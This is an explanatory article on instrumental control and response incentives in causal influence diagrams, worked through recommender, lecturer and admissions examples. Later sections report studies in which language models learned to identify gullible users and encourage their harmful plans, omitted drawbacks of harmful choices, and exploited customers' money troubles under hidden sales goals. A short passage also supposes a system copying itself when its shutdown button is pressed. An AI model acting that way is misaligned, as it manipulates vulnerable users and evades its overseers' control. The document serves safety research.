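# What the absence of an instrumental control incentive guarantees about an agent's behaviour

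## Drawing a decision as a causal graph

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when its decision can change its utility through that variable. The agent may be a person, a company or a trained AI system, and its utility is the score it makes decisions to maximise. AI safety researchers have developed the concept since 2019 because it lets a designer predict something about a system's behaviour from its task, without understanding the system's inner workings. Some designers have also tried to make systems safer by removing the incentive.

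The usual example of an instrumental control incentive is the content recommender in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021). An algorithm selects posts for a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. The posts also change the user's opinions, and a user with stronger opinions may click more, or more predictably. The designers are happy for the algorithm to match posts to the user's interests, but they do not want it to raise the click count by polarising people. Suppose they rework the objective so that the recommender gains nothing from a change in anybody's opinions. Its posts could still change a reader's mind, so working out what the new objective guarantees about its behaviour requires a precise account of what it means to gain something from a change in a variable.

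### Nodes, arrows and paths

That account starts from a causal influence diagram, which is a directed acyclic graph. Its nodes are joined by arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the same node. A decision node represents what the agent selects. A utility node represents what the agent maximises, and has no outgoing arrows. Every other variable is a structure node. An arrow into a structure or utility node shows that one variable directly influences another. Arrows into a decision node are information links, which show the only variables the agent observes before it decides.

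The recommender's diagram has five nodes. The user arrives with some original opinions. From past behaviour the system holds a profile of those opinions, and the profile is all it observes when it decides which posts to show. The original opinions and the posts together determine the user's influenced opinions, and the posts and the influenced opinions together determine the clicks. Written out, the arrows are:

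- original opinions → profile → posts
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks

A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, such as the one from posts through influenced opinions to clicks. If a directed path runs from one variable to another, the first is an ancestor of the second, and the second is a descendant of the first. For example, the original opinions are an ancestor of the clicks. They are not a descendant of the posts, because the posts cannot change what the user thought before seeing them.

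Influence travels only along directed paths. Information also travels against the arrows: wet ground is evidence of rain, although nobody can bring on rain with a hose. The rule for reading information off a graph is d-separation, which Judea Pearl and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked out in the 1980s. Take two variables, and a set Z of other variables whose values somebody already knows. Look at every path between the two, this time ignoring which way the arrows point. Z blocks a path in either of two cases:

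- The path passes through a member of Z, and the path's two arrows at that node do not both point into it.
- The path contains a collider, meaning a node that both neighbouring arrows on the path point into, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

If Z blocks every path, it d-separates the two variables.

An example helps explain the clause about colliders. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013), which dates from the 1980s, describes rain that wets a pavement on which John slips. Someone who knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about the rain from John's fall, because the wet pavement blocks the path. Now suppose that a broken pipe could also have wet the pavement. Rain and broken pipes are independent, so learning about one gives no evidence about the other. But once someone knows that the pavement is wet, discovering a broken pipe makes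 rain less likely, because the pipe already explains the water. In the recommender's diagram, the profile d-separates the original opinions from the posts. If the clicks are also known, the separation fails, because both the original opinions and the posts influence the clicks.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) explains that if Z d-separates two variables, they are independent given Z in every model with the same graph, whatever its parameters. If Z does not d-separate them, they are dependent given Z in at least one such model, and in almost all of them by a 1995 result of Christopher Meek's. So a missing connection in a diagram is enough to conclude that two variables are independent, while a connection shows only that they may be dependent.

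### Adding numbers

Predicting how many clicks a policy will earn requires a structural causal influence model, or "the model" for short, rather than a diagram alone. The model gives each variable except the decision a deterministic function that computes its value from its parents in the graph and one exogenous variable. The exogenous variables represent everything the diagram leaves out, such as temperament or mood. They have a probability distribution under which they are independent of one another, and they are the only source of chance in the model.

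The decision has no function until the agent supplies a policy, a rule that takes the agent's observations and returns a decision, possibly with a random element. With a policy, every variable has a function, and the model becomes an ordinary structural causal model, in which any question about probability or cause has a definite answer. Everitt and colleagues keep to a single decision, but this can be the choice of a whole policy for a longer task, so the model is less restricted than it sounds.

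They also use a smaller version of the recommender with three nodes, which are posts (D), opinion (O) and clicks (U). The posts are either political or apolitical. They leave the functions unspecified, so the numbers here are invented. The user sees ten posts and is either agitated or calm by the time the clicking starts. Political posts get 8 clicks from an agitated user and 3 from a calm one, while apolitical posts get 5 and 4. The exogenous variable behind clicks adds or subtracts one click with equal chance, so it doesn't change the averages. The exogenous variable behind opinion is temperament. Half of all users are impressionable, becoming agitated after political posts but staying calm after apolitical ones. Another 20% are always agitated, and 30% are always calm.

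If the agent shows everyone political posts, 70% of users end up agitated, and the expected number of clicks is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. If it shows everyone apolitical posts, 20% end up agitated, and the expected number of clicks is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2. A policy is optimal if it achieves the highest expected utility in the model, so the optimal policy here is to show political posts.

This recommender observes nothing before it decides. Suppose that it could see a profile that flags the users who are always calm. Temperament would then become a node of its own, with arrows to the profile and to opinion. A decision context is the set of values of the variables that the agent observes when it decides, so there would be two decision contexts, "flagged" and "not flagged". The optimal policy would now show apolitical posts to flagged users, because they click 4 times on those and 3 times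 on political ones. It would show political posts to everyone else. Expected clicks would rise to 6.8.

### Changing one thing at a time

An intervention, written do(X = x), forces the variable X to take the value x. Formally, it replaces X's function with the constant x and leaves all the other functions unchanged, so X no longer depends on its parents. In Carey's example, a sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Someone who notices healthy grass should be 90% confident that the sprinkler is on, but someone who lays healthy turf there should stay at 50%, because laying turf doesn't affect the sprinkler.

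A potential response is the value a variable takes under an intervention. In the three-node model, suppose the policy chooses political posts, and let *d* stand for apolitical ones. The opinion under do(D = *d*) is $O_d$. For an impressionable user, $O$ is agitated and $O_d$ is calm. The clicks under the same intervention are $U_d$, which averages 4.2.

However, the drop from 6.5 to 4.2 combines two effects. Apolitical posts leave people calmer, and they also attract different numbers of clicks from people in a given mood. A nested potential response separates these effects. It is the value a variable would take if another variable alone were set to what it would have been under a different decision. Here it is $U_{O_d}$, the number of clicks if each user held the opinion they would have had after apolitical posts, but the policy still showed political posts.

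| Temperament | Share of users | Clicks under the policy, $U$ | Clicks after do(D = *d*), $U_d$ | Nested response, $U_{O_d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionable | 50% | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Always agitated | 20% | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Always calm | 30% | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The nested response averages 4.0, which is 2.5 clicks below the policy's actual average, and the whole difference is due to the decision's effect on opinion. Forcing every user to be calm would lower the average further, to 3, because it would also calm the users who are always agitated, even after apolitical posts. In an Alignment Forum introduction to the subject, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest picturing two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through the chosen variable and one that affects it in every other way. Switching the first copy to apolitical posts and leaving the second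 unchanged gives $U_{O_d}$. The formal definition of the incentive will compare this quantity with the utility the policy actually obtains.

The construction comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001). In one of its examples, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the drug's effect through aspirin, a researcher would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken on the drug. No ordinary trial can do this, because nobody knows how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated, and once a patient has been treated, nobody can observe how that patient would have fared without the drug.

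This is also why the model needs functions, even though a table of probabilities for each variable would have been enough to get 6.5 and 4.2. Carey illustrates this with two models of the lawn. In the first, 90% of lawns are healthy exactly when watered, and 10% are healthy exactly when left dry. In the second, 10% are always healthy, 10% never are, and 80% are healthy exactly when watered. (Carey's own shares for the second model are 5%, 5% and 90%, which do not quite reproduce the first model's probabilities. The shares used here do.) No experiment that turns sprinklers on and off or replaces turf can distinguish the two models. But if a lawn is in fact healthy, the probability that it would be healthy with the sprinkler forced on is 90% in the first model and 100% in the second.

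Nested responses raise little practical concern for the three-node recommender. Pearl proved that when the exogenous variables are independent, an average like the 4.0 above follows from ordinary probabilities. Here it is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3, which can be calculated without knowing which users are impressionable. But independence is an assumption, and in larger graphs even that assumption may not be enough to determine the effect along a particular path. Carey acknowledges Thomas Richardson and James Robins's objection that quantities combining two incompatible worlds rest on assumptions no experiment could test, and he does not claim to avoid such quantities. A designer who writes down the functions can always compute a nested response, but its reliability depends on how accurate those functions are.

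### Where the tools came from

The diagrams are the older half of the framework and came from decision analysis, which helps people and firms choose under uncertainty. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) date the diagrams' invention to the mid-1970s and recall that a single diagram replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. The founding paper circulated as a technical report from 1981, and according to Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, readers had to track down a copy until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005.

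In an original influence diagram, only the arrows downstream of the decision are necessarily causal. Arrows elsewhere may represent only correlations. Every arrow in Pearl's structural models is causal, and the statistician Philip Dawid combined these models with influence diagrams in 2002. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) places the present model in that line of work and notes that, unlike an earlier hybrid called the Howard canonical form, the model has potential responses for every variable, including those upstream of the decision. These are needed to ask whether a decision would have been different if something before it had been different.

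Decision analysts drew these diagrams to help people make better decisions, whereas Everitt and colleagues draw them to predict what a system trained on a given objective will do. The first paper in this line, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), tried to identify an agent's possible incentives from the arrows alone, without using the exact probabilities.

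## 2019 to 2020: steering a variable separated from reacting to it

The earliest version of the incentive covered more variables than the present one. Under that version, an agent had an "intervention incentive" on a variable if it could earn more utility by setting the variable directly, on top of making its usual decision. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, gave a condition that amounts to

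$$\max_{\pi,\,g^X}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}] \;>\; \max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]$$

where $\pi$ is a policy and $g^X$ is any new rule for how X depends on its parents in the graph. The right side is the most the agent can expect as things stand. The left side is the most it could expect if it also chose the rule for X. Decision analysts call the difference the value of control, so an intervention incentive is simply a positive value of control.

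In the three-node recommender, the best policy earns 6.5 clicks per user. If the algorithm could also set every user's opinion, it would make them all agitated, show them political posts and earn 8. The value of control for opinion is therefore 1.5 clicks per user.

A diagram admits an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it. To check for an intervention incentive, a designer first forms the reduced graph by deleting every information link that an optimal agent can do without. An observation keeps its link only if it is d-connected to a utility node downstream of the decision, given the decision and the agent's other observations. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits an intervention incentive on X if and only if its reduced graph has a directed path from X to a utility node.

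One example is software that recommends a daily calorie intake to make its user fitter. Physical activity affects both the user's fitness and the step count on their fitness tracker. The software sees the step count and an estimate of walking distance, which the tracker calculates from the step count alone. The estimate adds no information to the count, so its link to the software's decision is removed, leaving no path from the estimate to fitness. Physical activity has a direct path to fitness, but the step count's only path runs through the software's decision. Controlling the count would help by making it more accurate, for instance through better firmware, so the software could give better advice. The 2019 concept therefore covered two different motives, changing the outcome and getting better information.

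### Incentives on things out of reach

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) identifies a fault in this definition. A chess program wins if its opponent resigns, so it always has an intervention incentive on the opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no way to cause one. Knowing that it has this incentive is useless for predicting how it will play.

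The same thing happens in the version of the recommender with a profile that flags users who are always calm. The best policy earns 6.8 clicks. If the algorithm could make every user "always agitated", it would earn 8, so temperament's value of control is 1.2, even though no post in the model can change anybody's temperament.

The 2019 paper had already warned that an incentive on a variable has no consequences if the decision cannot affect that variable, so long as the diagram is accurate. Its main application relied on the difference between having an incentive to control a variable and being able to control it. Suppose that investors ask a question-answering system for next week's price of a stock. Its answer may move the price, so a system rewarded for correct answers could gain from a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the counterfactual oracle, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017, a coin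 flip determines how each question is handled. On heads, people read the answer but the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later scores it against the truth. The state of the world still affects the reward on tails, so the intervention incentive remains. The scheme works because an unread answer cannot move the market, which a designer who looked only for intervention incentives would miss.

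There was also an argument for keeping unreachable variables on the list, since an agent may find a route that its designers left out of the diagram. The 2019 paper cites a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in *Super Mario* can make the game run arbitrary code, which could in principle let an agent rewrite its own score. Value of control doesn't depend on any arrow from the decision to the variable, so it would still flag the score in a diagram without that route. Carey and colleagues' replacement predicts behaviour better when the diagram is right but gives less protection when an arrow is missing.

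### The control incentive

The replacement combines the usefulness of controlling a variable with the ability to do so. Carey and colleagues called it a control incentive, and the word "instrumental" joined the name in 2021. In a model with a single decision D, there is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there exist a decision context $\mathbf{pa}_D$ with positive probability and an alternative decision $d$ such that

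$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}_D]$$

The left side is the average of the nested potential response. For opinion in the three-node recommender, it is 4.0 clicks, while the actual figure is 6.5, so opinion has a control incentive. Temperament would be the same whatever the posts were, so the two sides are equal and temperament has no control incentive.

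A diagram admits a control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X.

Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The choice affects test performance directly and through attendance, which also depends on student illness and the number of graduate students in the class. The lecturer has also read the reviews of a recent paper, which are unrelated to the class. Attendance and test performance can both have a control incentive because they lie on paths from the decision to the utility. The decision does not influence illness, the number of graduate students or the paper reviews, so none of these can have a control incentive.

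An invented example shows the effect of the quantifiers. The average mark is 40, plus 0.4 for each percentage point of attendance in the room, plus 5 if the lecture is online, because students can replay it. Half the time the class is all undergraduates, 80% of whom come to the room if the lecture is not online and 50% if it is. Otherwise the class is all graduate students, 80% of whom come either way. The lecturer knows which class it is.

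| Class | Average mark, not online | Average mark, online |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 72 | 65 |
| Graduate students | 72 | 77 |

The only optimal policy is to put the lecture online for graduate students but not for undergraduates. The undergraduates' mark is then 72, but it would be 60 if attendance alone fell to its online level. For graduate students, attendance is the same under both decisions, so the mark would not change. The definition requires a difference in at least one decision context, so attendance has a control incentive.

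It also requires only that the two sides differ, so the agent's actual effect on X may lower the utility. Suppose that replaying the lecture is worth 20 marks instead of 5. Going online is now best for undergraduates too, with an average of 80 against 72, even though it cuts attendance from 80% to 50%. If attendance alone went back to 80%, the average would be 92. There is still a control incentive on attendance, although the lecturer's best decision lowers attendance, which by itself loses marks. The incentive shows that the effect on attendance counts towards the utility, but not which way an optimal agent will push attendance.

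### The response incentive

The 2019 paper also defined an observation incentive, which an agent has on a variable if seeing it before the decision would raise expected utility. This concept had the same problem as the one in the chess program example. Carey and colleagues pointed out that a pilot whose altitude sensors are beyond repair would still have an observation incentive on altitude. They replaced it with a concept that covers only the variables an optimal decision actually depends on.

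There is a response incentive on a structure node X if, under every optimal policy, some intervention do(X = x) would change the agent's decision in at least one setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables, so that $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$. The lecturer's class is an example, since replacing undergraduates with graduate students moves the lecture online.

A variable has a response incentive only if every optimal policy reacts to it. If it has none, at least one optimal policy ignores the variable, but a particular optimal agent may still react to it. Suppose that replaying the lecture is worth 12 marks, so that undergraduates average 72 whether or not it is online. One optimal policy would then be to put their lecture online only after a bad review of the lecturer's paper. Another would be to ignore the reviews, so the reviews have no response incentive.

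A diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. X is one of the agent's observations, or a directed path leads from X to one of them. Call this observation W.
2. A directed path leads from the decision to a utility node U.
3. W is d-connected to U, given the decision and the agent's other observations.

The number of graduate students passes the test because the lecturer can learn it and it helps predict attendance. Student illness would be worth knowing, but the lecturer can't know it in advance, so it fails the first condition. The paper reviews fail the third condition. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues shortened the test to checking for a directed path from X to the decision in the reduced graph.

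The proof shows that if X fails the test, the observations downstream of X add no information about the utility beyond what the agent's other observations and its decision provide. Any optimal policy can therefore be altered to act as though those downstream observations always had the same fixed values. The altered policy is also optimal, and it never reacts to X.

For any diagram that passes, Carey and colleagues construct a model with the incentive. In its simplest form, a fair coin Z takes the value 1 or −1, and the utility is D × Z, so the agent does best by matching the coin. It observes W = X × Z, where X is normally 1, so it earns 1 every time by copying W. If X is forced to 0, W is 0 however the coin lands, and average utility falls to 0 under any policy. Since an optimal policy earned 1 before, its decision must have changed.

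The three tests classify the lecturer's variables as follows. The value-of-control column applies the 2019 criterion to the same diagram.

| Variable | Positive value of control | Control incentive | Response incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test performance | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Attendance | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Number of graduate students | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
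| Student illness | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Paper reviews | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

### Why no variable has both

No variable in the table, or in any other diagram with a single decision, can have both of the 2020 incentives. A control incentive on X requires a directed path from the decision to X, and a response incentive requires one from X to the decision. A variable with both would lie on a loop, and a causal influence diagram contains no loops. Each test rules out its incentive in every model with the diagram, whatever the model's functions and probabilities.

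Anything the agent has an incentive to react to therefore lacks a control incentive. Designers who check a recommender for a control incentive on users' original opinions will not find one, but they cannot infer from this how the recommender uses those opinions. It may use them to find articles a person will enjoy or to find people who will believe a hoax.

The exclusion applies to nodes, and one thing in the world may need several nodes. A user's opinion at breakfast can influence which posts the recommender chooses, and those posts can influence the user's opinion at lunch. In everyday terms, the recommender both reacts to the user's opinion and steers it. In the diagram, the breakfast opinion can have only a response incentive, and the lunchtime opinion can have only a control incentive.

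The 2019 concept put all of these variables in one category. A variable that can have a response incentive has a path to the decision in the reduced graph, and from there to the utility. A variable that can have a control incentive also has a path to the utility, so the diagram admits a positive value of control in both cases. Separating the two incentives made it possible to see that a design change aimed at one may leave the other unchanged.

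### Discrimination as a response

The best-developed example of a harmful response is discrimination. In 2017 Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed a standard called counterfactual fairness, under which a decision about a person should be the same as it would have been if that person's race, gender or other sensitive attribute had been different. Formally, a policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A if

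$$\Pr_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathbf{pa}_D, a) = \Pr_\pi(D = d \mid \mathbf{pa}_D, a)$$

for every decision $d$, every decision context $\mathbf{pa}_D$, and every pair of values $a$ and $a'$ for which the context and $a$ can occur together. To calculate the left side, one starts with an applicant's actual attribute and observed details, and uses them to update the probabilities of the exogenous variables. One then sets the attribute to $a'$ and works out the probability of each decision.

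Kusner and colleagues showed that a decision can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if the attribute is an ancestor of the decision. A theorem in both the 2020 and 2021 papers addresses when an agent gains from this unfairness, rather than just when it is possible: all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive.

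Half of the proof is immediate. Without a response incentive, some optimal policy makes the same decisions whatever the attribute is, and such a policy is fair. The other half is more complicated because fairness concerns probabilities, while a response incentive concerns individual decisions. A university could admit applicants by tossing a coin and let gender determine only whether heads or tails means admission. Changing an applicant's gender would then reverse the decision without changing anyone's chance of admission.

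Carey and colleagues avoid this problem by removing the randomness. They start with an optimal policy that is fair, put the possible decisions in a fixed order, and define a new policy that, in each context, always makes the first decision the fair policy might have made. Every decision the fair policy might make is optimal, so the new policy is optimal too. Changing the attribute does not change which decisions the fair policy might make, so the new policy makes the same decision before and after the change. Because this optimal policy does not respond to the attribute, there is no response incentive.

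Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to a university that predicts applicants' future grades. The predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. They assume that race affects which school a student attends and that gender has no effect on grades. The arrows are:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
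- gender → predicted grade

The predictor sees gender directly, so it could treat men and women differently. But gender contains no information about the grade, so the reduced graph omits its link. There is therefore no response incentive on gender, which means at least one optimal predictor is fair with respect to gender. Removing gender from the inputs would not reduce accuracy, and in this diagram it would also rule out the optimal predictors that use gender to break ties.

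Race is not an input to the predictor, but it influences which high school a student attends, and the high school helps predict the grade. The path from race to the prediction remains in the reduced graph, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students from one school later average 70, students from another average 60, and accuracy is measured by squared error. The best predictions are then 70 and 60. Some applicants from the second school would have attended the first if they had been of a different race. Every optimal predictor gives these applicants 60, but would have given them 70 in that case.

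The proposed remedy is to hide the high school from the predictor, which removes the response incentive on race. In this example, the school was the only useful input, so if the two schools are the same size, the best remaining prediction is 65 for everyone. Race adds nothing to accuracy while the predictor can see the school, but it would help the predictor guess a hidden school, so the unfairness would return if another input happened to correlate with race.

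People disagree about whether every response to a sensitive attribute is unfair. A study of admissions at Berkeley found that men had a higher admission rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues imagined two universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department, one to fill the right number of places in each department and the other to reduce the number of women. The path from gender to admission is the same in both, so gender can have a response incentive at either university. But only the second would benefit from knowing an applicant's gender as well as the department. On this view, a decision-maker is suspect when it has an observation incentive on the sensitive attribute.

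Carey and colleagues suggested combining the two tests, so that a problem counts as having an unfair incentive only if the attribute has both an observation incentive and a response incentive. Their example gives some reason for caution. A system predicts car accidents from a person's address and marital status. Race affects where people live, and the address affects how many accidents get recorded but not how many happen. Using the address helps the system match the records, so there is a response incentive on race. Race adds no information once the system knows the address, so there is no observation incentive. The combined test therefore passes a system that counterfactual fairness alone would flag, because the system gives people a worse rating when accidents in their area are more likely to be recorded.

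### Exploiting a weakness the agent did not cause

Besides discriminating, an agent can cause this kind of harm by seeking out people who are already vulnerable and treating them worse, without making anyone more vulnerable.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this behaviour in training. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and trained it further to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use, violence or theft. Users whose background implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded it for encouraging them, while those whose background implied independence rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the chatbot learned to recognise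 them from their background and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving the rest appropriate advice.

Each conversation in this setting had a single reply, so it fits a single-decision diagram well. The user's gullibility influences both the background the chatbot reads and the feedback. The damage comes from how the chatbot responds to gullibility, but gullibility has no control incentive because the reply cannot change how gullible the user already was. The chatbot also has no control incentive on the user's later drug use or theft, because the feedback arrives before the user acts on the advice.

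In another setting from the same experiments, users asked whether to try something harmful, then did or didn't do it, and their experience affected how they rated the rest of the conversation. The advice could affect the reward through the user's action, so the chatbot had a control incentive on that action, and it learned to leave out the drawbacks of the harmful choice. Removing that incentive might help these users, but it would not help the gullible users in the therapy setting.

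The users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues claim only that a minority of real users might give feedback like this. The behaviour would also be hard to spot, because the manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, looked for a similar response in models not specially trained to produce it. They asked 15 language models to act as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday scenarios. In one, an airline passenger chooses between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Each assistant had a hidden instruction to promote whichever option it did not recommend without the instruction. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence. For example, the customer said that money was extremely tight in one message and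 not an issue in the other. Comparing the replies to each pair is therefore much like intervening on the customer's disclosed situation.

Fourteen models promoted the option, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. Across the nine open-source models, the hidden goal raised the rate of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who were not, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. But customers who said they had nobody to talk to were exploited no more than others, and those who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who claimed some knowledge.

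Two other language models labelled the replies and agreed only moderately on what counted as exploitation, although human annotators largely confirmed the labels they agreed on. The assistants were also following an instruction and had not been trained to maximise sales. The experiment therefore shows that many current models respond to a customer's weakness when they have something to sell, but it can't show that every optimal salesperson would, as a response incentive requires.

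### Responses that designers want

Most useful behaviour depends on response incentives, so removing them altogether would be a poor solution. A recommender that ignored its users' interests would be useless to them. Carey and colleagues' list of ordinary incentives includes a robot's incentive to watch for obstacles on the ground.

A person presses a shutdown button before the system decides what to do next, so the button is upstream of the decision, and the system can obey it only by responding to it. Everitt and colleagues note that designers may therefore want a response incentive. Without one, at least one optimal policy acts the same whether or not the button is pressed.

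But a response incentive does not specify what the response will be. A system that copies itself to another computer whenever somebody presses its shutdown button responds to the button as much as one that switches itself off. Work on shutdown from 2023 therefore treats obedience as a separate condition.

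## 2021: what the settled definition guarantees when the incentive is absent

In 2021 Everitt and colleagues tied the control incentive to a particular decision context. Take a model with a single decision D, and let $\mathbf{pa}_D$ be one of its decision contexts. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X in that context if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}_D]$$

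As in 2020, the left side is the average nested potential response, and the right side is the average utility the agent actually gets.

A designer who wants to protect X can check for an instrumental control incentive on X in two ways. One is to write down a full model and compare the two sides of the definition. The other is to check whether the diagram has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Either method can show that the incentive is absent, but a missing path guarantees far more than a calculation in one model.

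### Negating the definition

The 2021 formula does not specify which decision $d$ stands for. The 2020 version by Carey and colleagues explicitly requires that, for each optimal policy, the two sides differ for at least one alternative decision. If the 2021 formula is read the same way, the incentive is present in a decision context when every optimal policy has at least one such $d$.

Negating this reverses each part. "Every optimal policy" becomes "some optimal policy", "at least one decision" becomes "every decision", and "unequal" becomes "equal". The incentive is therefore absent when there is some optimal policy $\pi^*$ for which

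$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}_D] \quad\text{for every decision } d$$

This is a modest guarantee. There may be many optimal policies, and the equation needs to hold for only one, which the agent might not follow. Even for that policy, the equation compares averages, so X could make a large difference in individual cases. Neither side of the equation measures X itself, so the policy may also change X a great deal.

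### Contexts and alternative decisions

The 2021 definition requires every optimal policy to show a difference in the same decision context, whereas the 2020 version let different policies show it in different contexts. Proving that a model has no incentive on X at all therefore requires a single optimal policy that passes the equality test in every context under the 2020 version, while the 2021 version allows a different policy for each context.

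This makes no practical difference when there is only one decision, by a short argument worked out here. What the agent does in one context doesn't affect what it earns in another, so a policy is optimal exactly when it decides optimally in every context that can occur. Changing X to $X_d$ doesn't alter the context either. If the decision affects X, then X comes after everything the agent observed, and if it doesn't, $X_d$ is the same as X. So for each context, one can take an optimal policy that passes the test there, then build a single policy that copies the matching one in each context. This combined policy is optimal and passes the test in every context.

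The choice of $d$ can change the answer. Suppose a recommender shows a user either football posts or music posts. The posts put the user in the mood for their subject, and the user clicks once if their mood matches the posts. Either policy therefore gets 1 click. The user would not click if they saw football posts in the mood that music posts create, or music posts in the mood that football posts create.

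If each policy can have its own $d$, the mood has an instrumental control incentive. The football policy fails the equality test when $d$ is music, the music policy fails it when $d$ is football, and a random mixture of the two fails it for either. But if the same $d$ must work for all optimal policies, there is no incentive, because setting $d$ to football makes no difference to a policy that already shows football posts. The recommender gets its click only because its posts affect the user's mood, so the 2020 wording gives the more sensible answer.

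### When the diagram has no path

The graphical test, a directed path from D through X to a utility node, stayed the same in 2021. Half of the proof shows that a missing path rules the incentive out, and it establishes more than that. If there is no such path, then

$$U_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = U(\varepsilon)$$

for every policy, every decision $d$ and every setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables.

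To see why, fix a policy and a setting, so that every variable has a definite value. An intervention on one variable can change only that variable and its descendants. If any other variable changed, one of its parents must have changed, and one of that parent's parents, and so on. Following the arrows backwards would eventually lead to the variable under intervention, so the changed variable would be a descendant after all. There are then two cases:

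- **No directed path from D to X.** Forcing D to take the value $d$ cannot change X, so $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$. Setting X to the value it already has changes nothing, so the utility stays the same.
- **No directed path from X to a utility node.** Forcing X to take any value leaves the utility unchanged, and $X_d(\varepsilon)$ is one such value.

At least one case must apply, because a path from D to X and a path from X to a utility node would together form the path that the diagram lacks. If there are several utility nodes, U is their sum, and the argument applies to each of them. Since the two utilities are equal in every setting, their averages are equal in every decision context, so no model with this diagram has the incentive.

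The other half of the proof shows that whenever a directed path runs from D to a utility node through X, some model has an instrumental control incentive on X. In one such model, D is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is always 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which earns 1. If X took the value it has under decision 0, every later variable on the path would copy that 0 and the utility would be 0 instead of 1, so the incentive is present.

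This chain of copies is an unrealistic recommender, and it shows only that the arrows alone cannot rule out the incentive. In a real system with the same arrows, the effect through X might be strong, weak or zero. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their results do not help to compare the strength of different incentives, and in their later Alignment Forum introduction they left measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work.

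The two kinds of absence compare as follows:

| | Incentive absent in one model | No path in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Policies covered | At least one optimal policy | Every policy, optimal or not |
| Utility if X were as under $d$ | The same on average | The same in every outcome of chance |
| Functions and probabilities | Only those in the model | Any that fit the diagram |

The last row is especially useful to designers, who often know which variables feed into a reward without knowing how people will react to the system. The guarantee still depends on the diagram being correct.

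### Models that lack the incentive although their diagrams admit it

A tie between optimal policies can hide an agent's use of a variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) describes a recommender that earns 1 if a user watches something and 0 otherwise. Half of users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the recommender knows each user's preference. Users watch content that matches their preference, but they also watch addictive content whatever they prefer. The two optimal deterministic policies are to always match the user's preference and to show everyone addictive content.

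In Ward and colleagues' version, addictive content leads straight to watching. Suppose instead that it works by creating a craving, which becomes a separate node X between the content and the watching. The diagram now has a path from the decision through craving to the utility, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on craving. The results for this extended version, worked out here, are:

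| Policy | User has a craving | Utility | Utility if craving were as under the other policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the preference | No | 1 | 1 |
| Show addictive content | Yes | 1 | 0 |

The matching policy earns 1 whether or not the user has a craving. It is optimal and passes the equality test for every $d$, which is enough to make the incentive absent. But the addictive policy is optimal too, and it earns its utility entirely by making users crave the content. Someone who found no incentive on craving could therefore still end up with a recommender that addicts every user.

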